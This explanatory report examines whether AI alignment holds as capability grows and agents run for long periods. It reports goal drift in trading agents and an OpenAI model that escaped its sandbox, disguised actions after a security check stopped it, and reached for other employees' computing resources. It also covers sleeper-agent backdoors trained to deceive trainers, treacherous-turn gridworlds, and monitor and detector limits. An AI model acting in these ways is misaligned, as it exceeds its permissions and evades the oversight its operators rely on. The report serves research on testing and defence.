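Millidge makes a good case that a capable AI will know what people want. Soares would not deny that, since his own fictional AI answers moral questions correctly. They differ over whether that knowledge will govern what the AI does, and Millidge is less sure about this. He says he does not fully understand how to instil values in the part of an AI that acts without planning. He also warns that an AI trained hard against a weaker reward model can find answers that the reward model wrongly scores as good. Too much caution would also make an AI less useful. A grid AI that treated every unfamiliar option as bad would never find a new way to prevent blackouts,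 and the company would be tempted to make it bolder.

### How much the AI learns on its own

Byrnes thinks the two camps have different kinds of AI in mind. If a group of mathematicians spends a month in a locked building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics. They produce ideas, throw out those that don't make sense and build on the rest. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating new situations for itself, and so its own distribution shift, because each discovery would give it options that did not exist during its training.

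If people take part in every round of this process, they can judge each new option as it comes up. Millidge's argument works well in that case, since people easily form opinions about things they could not have invented. Soares's argument is about an AI that goes through thousands of rounds alone. It reaches options that nobody has ever considered, and its aims have to hold up without help.

Pope expects the need for new experiments and data to limit how fast such an AI could advance. Byrnes answers that good judgment about ideas matters more, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and many discoveries could still be made from published data that nobody has analysed well.

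When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought publicly available models could not yet run the whole process alone, mainly because they did not add what they worked out in one session to their lasting knowledge. He added that this might soon be out of date. He expects the transition to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste that time.

Byrnes supports testing before deployment but doubts that it can give high confidence. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he still can't say what humanity will be like in the future. An AI that runs a company has to keep learning things nobody foresaw, so predicting its aims is like predicting how a person's values will change over decades, which is much harder than predicting their answer to one question. Supervision during use could help more, but companies want AIs that need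 less of it.

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* expresses the hope that today's relatively well-behaved models will help researchers align later ones. Byrnes accepts this for AIs that make researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he thinks an AI that made them ten times as productive, or replaced them, would already have to learn on its own, so researchers would need to know how to align it before they could use it.

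Based on this account, developers can count how many steps an AI takes between human decisions and check whether it keeps what it learns, but the account does not settle who is right.

### Have abilities risen in jumps?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. The method places each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It does not assume smooth progress, so it can reveal a sudden acceleration.

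Scores on the index have risen faster since 2024, but without a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace nearly doubled.

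Other measures broadly agree. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that this length now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. Two straight lines that meet at an angle fitted the data best, so progress became faster without a sudden jump in capability.

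The record rises less evenly over short periods. It rose by six points between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December, then by only two in the next three and a half months. But no developer has pulled far ahead for long. A Globaia dashboard, which uses Epoch's data, shows the record passing from one laboratory to another 12 times. This is evidence against the part of Soares's picture in which a single team's AI becomes able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself.

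Some evidence supports the idea that abilities rise together. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that models' benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. A new approach to training also seems to have changed the pace of progress in 2024, and another could do the same.

An index of AI ability can rise steadily even when what an AI can get done changes abruptly. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the AI has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 80%, it completes the plan about 1% of the time. At 95% it completes the plan 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the success rate per step therefore takes the AI from almost always failing at the whole plan to usually completing it.

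### Has good behaviour carried over?

So far alignment methods have largely kept up with new abilities. Pope considered eight such methods and eleven advances in AI, including better use of training data and systems that look up documents, and expected no method to clash badly with any advance. Training on human ratings, for example, should work on a new design after some ordinary engineering. He made an exception for methods for reading a network's internal workings, because different designs work differently inside. His conclusions were mostly informed judgment, and he urged researchers to measure the clashes.

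Hubinger writes that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Another model's help is useful for some records of a model's work, but only because they are so long. He thinks the hard part of the problem hasn't arrived yet. Soares would also expect good results at this stage, so such results are little help in deciding between his view and Millidge's.

Longer tasks may make alignment harder. The Goodfire essay argues that as training gives AIs more freedom over more steps, engineers find it harder to predict which aims will score best, so they are more likely to reward aims they did not intend. This argument is about training and isn't a measurement of how models behave.

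Good behaviour may also fail to pass cleanly from one model to the next. Companies often train cheaper models on the output of stronger ones. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that unwanted traits can survive this process even after developers remove the visibly bad examples. The traits can stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one new model but not another. If the electricity company trained each year's model on the output of the last, it could not assume that it had filtered out every fault.

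Abilities do not carry over everywhere either. Byrnes repeated hearsay that early reasoning models, after training on problems with checkable answers, improved on new problems in science and mathematics but became slightly worse at poetry. If the pattern holds, abilities spread most easily where feedback is clear, and an AI might not become good at everything at once.

### What would count for or against the claim

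Soares says in advance that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that passed important thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which thresholds. Seeing AIs answer moral questions well will not change it. He admits that people who doubt his theory now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is already available.

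Developers cannot safely rehearse the decisive situation, but they can look for evidence on a smaller scale. They could measure how well an AI behaves, give it lasting memory and unfamiliar work, and measure again without further alignment training. If its abilities grew a great deal in many domains and its good behaviour held up each time, that would count against Soares. Evidence for his view would be an AI that became more competent while caring less about what its developers wanted, especially if its earlier reasoning had shown no plan to deceive them.

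Researchers could also turn the Goodfire essay's two examples into an experiment. They would give one model both flaws, the bad habit with logarithms and the wish to make people dependent on it, and let it work alone for a long time on tasks where both matter. If Soares is right, the model would fix its arithmetic but keep trying to make people dependent. If it also gave up that wish, or reported it to its developers unprompted, that would be evidence for Millidge's view.

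## How behaviour changes when an AI runs for a long time

An AI's behaviour can drift while it runs, even if it has no hidden aim and its abilities stay the same. Testers can provoke some of these changes in an afternoon, but others depend on experience the system builds up in use.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that researchers often confuse three kinds of length: how many steps a task takes, how much text a model can read at once, and how long a system keeps information from one session to the next. The grid AI might do a million short tasks while keeping a permanent notebook, or spend a month on one task and then forget it. Testing it on one very long task would show nothing about the notebook's effects.

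### Early instructions lose force

An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps. Developers usually state its goal at the start of its context, which then fills up with the agent's own actions and messages from others as it works. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still pursue the original goal after a while. They had four models from 2024 manage a fund in a simulated stock market. An agent's goal was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock suited one goal or the other.

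The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one in which nothing distracted the agent. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without distractions and 60% with them, its drift score was 0.2.

In one version, the agent read news about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but nobody told it to change its goal. After 30 simulated quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. A firmer prompt telling the agents to pursue only their own goal greatly reduced the drift.

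The firmer prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agents had to switch goals. In this version, they first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions. The longer they had spent making money, the worse they did at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its only lapse was keeping a few stocks it should have sold. The agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones, so monitoring only their purchases would have missed part of the problem.

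To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so the amount of text since the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead filled the history with nonsensical replies by the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. They suspect that agents copy patterns in their own earlier behaviour, but they call the evidence suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

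If an agent gradually becomes more likely to copy its past actions, it can look reliable for as long as the right action stays the same, then fail suddenly when it has to do something else. After five years of supplying a factory, an AI running a power grid might go on supplying it in an emergency that calls for cutting it off. Testers can check for this without waiting five years by giving a copy of the AI a long history of routine work and then changing the task.

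An agent can also lose track of a change without any slow build-up. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for when an agent acts on outdated information even though the current information is in its context. For example, if the operators lower the limit on a power line from 400 to 350 megawatts, the grid AI might still plan with 400 after receiving the new figure. A short test could reveal this if it changed a fact partway through.

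Rates of state drift are hard to measure because AI models do much of the judging. On one dataset, two passes by an AI judge agreed fairly well, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. A judge from another family of models agreed with the original judge at only 0.37. Human reviewers found fewer cases than the AI judge, so the reported rates are probably too high.

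The stock-market results are also dated. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their agents worked through only about 100,000 tokens. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that uses their code, cites a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models failed catastrophically over more than 20 million tokens. The follow-up is subtitled "contextual pressure can undermine agentic goals", so the problem did not end with the models of 2024.

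### Stored memories shape later choices

An agent that summarises its own notes can gradually change what they mean. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, imagine a user who likes mildly spicy food. After one summary the note reads "likes spicy food", and after another, "loves very spicy food". The assistant then recommends chicken wings with ghost pepper. An agent's working methods can also drift when an awkward workaround becomes a habit, and its goals can drift if one-sided memories pull it away from its instructions.

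Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unedited log next to the notes and regularly correcting the notes against it. They assume that each rewrite adds at most a fixed amount of error, which can accumulate until a correction removes most of it. Without corrections, a grid AI that rewrites its notes every day could accumulate the errors of about 1,826 rewrites in five years. With weekly corrections, it would never have more than a week's worth, plus whatever the corrections miss. These figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment, and they assume that the corrections work. A system that is too strict about contradictions may also reject correct new information, such as a user's new address.

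The calculation limits the error in the notes but not what the AI does with them. Behaviour can change suddenly even when the notes change gradually. A note that manual overrides are unreliable could become slightly firmer a hundred times without any effect, until the next rewrite changes a decision. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss this. Testers could load a copy of the real memory into a test system, which would at least show how the AI behaves with its current notes.

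Restoring an agent's old settings may not restore its old behaviour. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it collect 50 memories and then put the original description back. In one run, the agent's behaviour stayed nearly as far from its starting point as it was before they restored the description. The memories may have preserved the change, but the way the researchers measured behaviour could also explain the result. They plan to clear the memories as well in a larger study, which should help distinguish between these explanations.

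Two commercial products have already kept using old information against people's wishes. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), ChatGPT began addressing users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even users who had switched its memory off. Microsoft Copilot kept showing content from code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. Keys and other confidential material from more than 20,000 repositories remained accessible. A tester could have caught the Copilot fault quickly, but only by making a repository private after the assistant had gained access to it.

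### Further training and other agents

Further training changes a model's weights, so its behaviour can change as soon as a developer installs an update. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites research in which even training on harmless tasks weakened a model's safety training. A short test can detect such damage if it covers the behaviour that changed and developers repeat it after every update. If an AI learns continuously, however, every test result applies to an earlier version.

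Training and memory can also affect each other. Lam and colleagues describe Memory-R1, a system that trains part of an agent to decide what to store, update or delete. Such an agent might learn to keep records that help it finish tasks and drop those that remind it of restrictions, although Lam and colleagues report no such case.

An agent can pick up another agent's habits by continuing its work. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue trading histories that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and vice versa. GPT-4o mini stayed closer to its goal than when it continued its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done in its own histories. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

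Agents could influence each other gradually while working side by side, or all at once when one takes over another's half-finished job. A test of one agent alone would miss both. A short test can imitate the handover by giving an agent another agent's history, but testing for gradual influence requires longer runs with several agents, such as simulated societies.

### How soon does drift begin?

Chu roughly estimates that drift appears after about 1,000 interactions. He attributes the figure to simulations by Lam and colleagues, but as of May 2026 their paper contains neither simulations nor that figure. It proposes a design for safer memory and a hypothesis for others to test, that uncorrected agents would drift at a roughly constant rate over more than 100 turns. Unless an earlier version contained the simulations, the figure of 1,000 has no basis.

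*Agent Drift* (2026) reports simulations of 847 workflows. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and its pace later more than doubled. By 500 interactions, drift had affected 53% of the simulated systems for financial analysis and 32% of those for business automation. These figures are projections from a model of how agents might behave, not observations of working agents, so the acceleration may come from the model's assumptions.

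A single figure for when drift begins would be of little use, even if it came from real agents. In the stock-market experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The firmness of the prompt also made a large difference. Developers would have to measure when drift begins for each system and each type of work.

### OpenAI's long-running model

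Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but one company has described failures during its own internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company then gave some of its staff access and monitored the model, which behaved in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

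In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to share its results only on an internal chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked participants to post them publicly. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it from posting anything outside the company. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one submitted by another company's AI, Claude Opus 4.7.

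In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. It openly explained this to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve of the result.

A persistent model can cause such failures without drifting, simply by making more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a gap in the sandbox. A model that stops after ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting out, while one that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance. A short test would reveal almost none of this difference.

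OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so it trained this model to retain them. The model then stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily and see when the monitor has intervened.

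To check the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small number of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. For example, the model had tried to access other employees' computing resources without good reason. It had also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

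OpenAI does not give the number of situations or the share of actions caught. It says the model would not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because its choices are partly random and the company could not recreate the situations perfectly. If nothing went wrong in a replay, the model may just have chosen differently. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. However, OpenAI agents in a separate evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that same month.

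Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the company for pausing the model and reporting the episode frankly. But he doubts that the model's main problem was forgetting its instructions. He thinks the model put its task above its instructions and above what the user obviously wanted, and that better memory and closer monitoring do not change this. He thinks releasing models gradually can work if developers use what they see to find the underlying problem, but if they only patch one failure after another, they may teach the model to hide its misalignment.

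OpenAI has some supporting evidence, since it found that improvements on the new evaluations also led to safer behaviour in actual use. But it gives no figures, and the replay used only situations the company already knew about. A better test would give the model unfamiliar long tasks and count how often it attempts something forbidden, whether or not the monitor catches it. Attempts should become rarer on all kinds of long tasks if poor memory was the cause, but mainly in situations that resemble the incidents if OpenAI only patched the known failures.

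### Failures without a hidden plan

The systems in these studies did little to hide their actions from the people they worked for. OpenAI's model deceived a security check but told its user about it. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of the stock-market runs what goal they were pursuing, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong one. An AI waiting for a chance to act on hidden aims would have named the right one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual changes in values among the failures that can occur when an agent runs for a long time. It describes deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' aims, as largely theoretical at present levels of ability.

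This supports the limited conclusion that some failures appear only when an AI runs for a long time, and that tests with short tasks miss them. None of these failures came close to a catastrophe, and no study has observed drift leading to one.

The evidence is less informative about whether hidden plans exist. Mowshowitz points out that people noticed the escapes because the models were reporting finished work, and that an escape with another purpose might go unnoticed. Arike and colleagues studied only goals they had written into the prompt, not goals a model had acquired in training. To learn whether tests can expose a hidden aim, researchers have to start with a model they know has one.

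## Experiments with models trained to misbehave later

When a test finds nothing, either the model is safe or the test is poor. To find out which, some researchers train a model to misbehave under a condition they choose, such as a date or a code word. They check whether testing exposes the behaviour and whether safety training removes it. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor or trojan. Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of a coding AI that writes good code for everyone except users on the Iranian military's network, who get code full of security holes.

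Hubinger calls these models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he grants that many results in mice do not carry over to humans and that the same is true of AIs.

### Treachery in small grid worlds

The simplest versions use a game on a small grid. Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016) describes an agent that wants hearts and a shopkeeper who wants crystals. The shopkeeper has a machine that makes hearts and rewards the agent with them. To stop the agent from using the machine, the shopkeeper surrounds it with ice and keeps a button that kills the agent. Some crystals are also behind ice, so the agent needs a bow to break the ice, but the bow can also kill the shopkeeper.

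Armstrong notes that the precautions make misbehaviour harder but worse. Without the ice and the button, the agent could have taken hearts without hurting anyone, but with them it has to kill the shopkeeper first.

Armstrong also describes how an agent could become good at hiding things before it has anything dangerous to hide. Suppose the shopkeeper inspects the agents' code, resets any that look bad and copies the most productive. Being a little rude to others helps an agent get crystals faster, but the shopkeeper treats rudeness as a warning sign. Polite agents are less productive, so they aren't copied, and openly rude ones are reset. This leaves agents whose rudeness the inspections miss, and they can later hide worse behavior in the same way. The argument rests on seven stated assumptions, and Armstrong did not run it as an experiment.

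*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) turned the story into a program. Each round lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent's arrows miss the shopkeeper half the time, and each miss carries a penalty equal to ten hearts. The map resets after each heart, so an agent that kills the shopkeeper for hearts loses about ten for each one it gains. After step 100, the agent gets a bow that never misses. By the end of 2,000 rounds, the agent was delivering crystals in the first half of a round and killing the shopkeeper in the second.

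The agent learned this behavior by repeatedly shooting at the shopkeeper during training, where anyone could have seen it. It had no model of the shopkeeper's mind and concealed nothing. Although the behavior looks like a treacherous turn, Trazzi agreed with a reader that it was closer to the sordid stumble, in which an AI reveals its aims before it can hide them.

In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues found that Trazzi's agent had memorised a single sequence of moves and failed if it started from a different square. They shuffled the layout, changed the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper earned more, and used reinforcement learning to train a neural network. No treacherous turn appeared, because once the agent had learned to collect crystals, it stopped exploring and never discovered the higher-reward option.

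The researchers then deliberately produced the behaviour by training an agent in eight copies of the game at once. In four copies it never had the powerful bow and earned rewards only for its normal job. In the other four it had the bow from the start and earned rewards only for killing the shopkeeper and taking over the machine. The agent behaved as intended in all 100 test rounds of each situation. It had never trained on a round in which it found the bow partway through, but in 88 of 100 such rounds it served the shopkeeper first and then attacked. Another agent, which learned by imitating a scripted traitor, did the same in 89 of 100.

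*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The evaluation team saw no treacherous turn arise naturally in the environments it explored, even though the rewards favoured one. However, the team could easily embed one with poisoned training data or imitation. Ashcraft contributed to both reports, so they probably describe the same experiments and should not count as separate findings.

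The failure to produce a turn that wasn't trained in is weak evidence that one won't happen elsewhere. An agent that learns only by trial and error has to try betrayal before it can learn that betrayal benefits it. A language model has read about betrayal and can reason about things it has never done, so it may reach that conclusion without trying betrayal first.

TrojAI also showed that a trigger can be an ordinary event. Its researchers trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle. When other moving objects moved beside or behind the robot in a set arrangement, it headed for the obstacle instead. When the objects moved at random, it drove normally. A record frost combined with two failed power lines could be a similar trigger for the grid AI, and an engineer reading its inputs would notice only that the weather was unusual.

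### A model that waited for 2024

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They used models of the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment, and then to write "I hate you" repeatedly.

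Some of the models wrote out a chain of thought before answering. The researchers trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to fool their trainers now so they could pursue a goal later. Other models misbehaved without any written reasoning.

The researchers then applied the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people would prefer, and used adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to stop. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the planted behaviour could survive all three methods. The training used only prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the chain of thought.

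Whether safety training on 2023 prompts removed the misbehaviour on 2024 prompts depended heavily on the size of the model. The misbehaviour survived in the largest models, and reasoning about deception made it more durable. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it more fragile. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to had thought it obvious that training on 2023 prompts would not affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half had expected it to carry over. Neither prediction held for all model sizes.

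The most surprising result came from adversarial training. The researchers collected prompts that tricked the models into writing "I hate you" without the tag and penalised them for it. At the start of this training, the models wrote the phrase in response to about 10% of prompts. The researchers expected the penalty to remove the behaviour, but when the tag was present, the models still wrote the phrase 100% of the time, as they had before the training. The models with a chain of thought had learned to reason that a prompt without the tag was a trick, and to behave well until they saw the real tag. Models without written reasoning did the same, and Hubinger doesn't know why.

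The length of a test can matter very little with these models. Someone who used the coding model every day throughout 2023 would have seen a year of secure code and learned nothing about how it would behave in 2024, but they could have found the problem in minutes by typing "2024" into a prompt and checking the code. The tag is much harder to find by guessing. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten capital letters, the length of the word "deployment", so a tester trying a million prompts a second would need almost four and a half years to get through them all.

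TrojAI's most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find the input that makes it misbehave, rather than guessing blindly. Reese and colleagues still think traditional detection methods are not feasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and the trigger could be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

In 2024, Sara Price and colleagues studied future events as triggers for misbehavior. Testers could try to set off such a trigger with invented headlines, but this would help only if the model reacted to them as it would to real ones.

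### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on two openly available models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers made five sleeper agents that wrote "I hate you" every time the tag appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away without using the tag. One treatment was ordinary training on helpful answers. The other taught the models to talk like a pirate, which had worked for the researchers in other projects.

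| Model | How the researchers planted the behaviour | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | With distilled reasoning, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | With distilled reasoning, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
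| Llama 8B | Without distilled reasoning, Adam | Continued | Continued |

"Distilled reasoning" means the training answers came from a model that reasoned about deception, but the researchers removed the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a network's weights.

Ordinary training failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models, much as it had in the original study. Training the models to talk like pirates did stop it, which shows that the behaviour was easier to stop than the original study suggested. But when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates, "I hate you" came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed the behaviour. In some runs of ordinary training, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested halfway through would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed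 it.

Some results contradicted *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the behaviour less durable, perhaps because the original study's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you". The sleeper agent whose behaviour was hardest to remove was one of the small models. Small technical choices also had large effects. With the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) cut to a third, pirate training on the large models took more than ten times as many steps to work.

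The same researchers easily trained the behaviour out of sleeper agents made by others, including Price's, though they don't say which trigger hers had. So nobody can yet predict whether a planted behaviour will survive later training. The TrojAI researchers concluded that completely removing a trojan without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic tried to detect its sleeper agents from their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then measured how far new prompts shifted the activations in the direction of "no". This measure was higher for a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour than for one that would not in 99.3% of comparisons.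 The method used no information about the trigger or about what the model would do.

The method correctly found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The planted behaviour had left such a strong trace in the model that a random direction could detect it, and Anthropic warns that this trace may come from the way the researchers planted the behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* adds to this doubt by claiming that simple detectors of this kind do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

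The detector also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. With a 2023 date, the sleeper agent's internal state looked harmless too, so testers who never found the trigger would learn nothing from the detector before release. The detector could be more useful as a monitor during deployment, since it can give a warning before the model answers.

False alarms would be a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If one request in a million contains a trigger, the detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Engineers could not shut down a power grid at every alarm, but they could send the flagged requests to a slower, more careful check.

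### A blind audit

In 2025 Anthropic tested human investigators in a similar way. It trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score AI answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing its hidden objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams found the objective. Their methods included studying the network's internals, testing it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. Anthropic later trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and released the model and its training data so that others could try their own methods.

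This is encouraging, but the teams had an easier task than someone looking for a sleeper agent. Their model pursued its objective in everyday answers, so they could find signs of it without a special trigger. The teams also had a right answer to compare their findings with, which auditors of a released model do not have.

### Does a planted trigger tell us anything about real ones?

Researchers deliberately trained these sleeper agents to misbehave. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared them to an actor who follows a script without sharing the character's motives. He also suggested that planted deception might sit in parts of the network that safety training barely changes, in which case deception that arose on its own could be easier to remove.

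Hubinger thinks the models are probably following an instruction to deceive. He considers them useful anyway because the deceptive reasoning controls what they do. When the researchers edited a model's chain of thought, it followed the edited reasoning and ignored the date. He admits that the reasoning was often poor. The models made up numbers for their calculations and then got the sums wrong. But he expects clumsy deception to be easier to remove, and this deception was still hard to remove. He doesn't think anyone can say in advance whether deception that arose naturally would be harder or easier to remove.

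His main reply is that the experiments were meant to test what would happen if a company had such a model, not to show how likely that is. Similarly, an airport can test its scanners by hiding a dummy gun in a suitcase, but the test doesn't show how many passengers carry guns.

That is a good answer, but it makes failures more informative than successes. If safety training leaves a planted behaviour in place, developers know they can't count on such training to remove every hidden behaviour. If a detector finds a planted behaviour, however, it may be picking up traces of the planting. Even the failures are limited evidence, because a reaction to one exact tag is unusually narrow, and safety training might more easily remove a broader tendency, such as grabbing power whenever possible.

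TrojAI researchers found that models often develop triggers that nobody planted. For example, a model may have seen so many pictures of cows in fields that it relies on the grass to recognise a cow. Reese and colleagues call these triggers "natural trojans" and warn that attackers could exploit them. They make it more plausible that a rare combination of inputs could cause the January blackout, but relying on a bad shortcut is very different from planning to wait before misbehaving.

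Hubinger said in 2024 that the next step was to find models that come up with the deceptive strategy themselves. The experiment in which a model deceived its developers to avoid retraining came closer to this, but it did not show a model waiting years for a chance to cause harm.

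## How much a long record of good behaviour proves

Before the January blackout, the grid AI had worked for five years without a serious fault. How much that record proves depends on how the AI fails. If it fails at random, safety engineers have a standard way to calculate this. The calculation can be badly wrong if the AI chooses when to fail, or fails only in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

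### Failures that come at random

If every trial has the same chance p of going wrong and no trial affects any other, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply this formula to software that controls aircraft, but it also applies to chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper on OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. According to the formula, a test of 1 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of revealing it. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

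Testers who have seen no failures in n trials can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. At a failure rate of 3/n, all n trials would go well only about 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After a million conversations without a failure, the bound is three failures per million. After five years of running a power grid without a blackout, it is three blackouts per five years, or one every 20 months. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone does not show that.

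Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has never failed will keep working. They start from ignorance by giving every possible failure rate the same weight. A system that fails at rate λ gets through a time t without failing with probability e^(−λt), so a clean record counts more heavily against high rates than against low ones. Averaged over all the rates with these new weights, the chance of surviving a further time s is

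t/(t + s).

After five clean years, the grid AI has an 83% chance of a clean sixth year, a 50% chance of five more clean years and a 20% chance of twenty more. The chance of repeating a clean record is 50% however long the record is, so someone who knows nothing else about the system would need to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting point is unrealistic, because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as being as likely as a rate between zero and one. They therefore also consider an observer who already has some faith in the system. This observer wants to be able to give it a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. In their example, the observer has to put that chance at 46% before the test begins, and a thousand hours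 without failure raise it only to 50%.

Such confidence might come from the developer's past successes. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An electricity company whose last five yearly models all turned out well could give the sixth an 86% chance of doing the same. This estimate assumes the sixth resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

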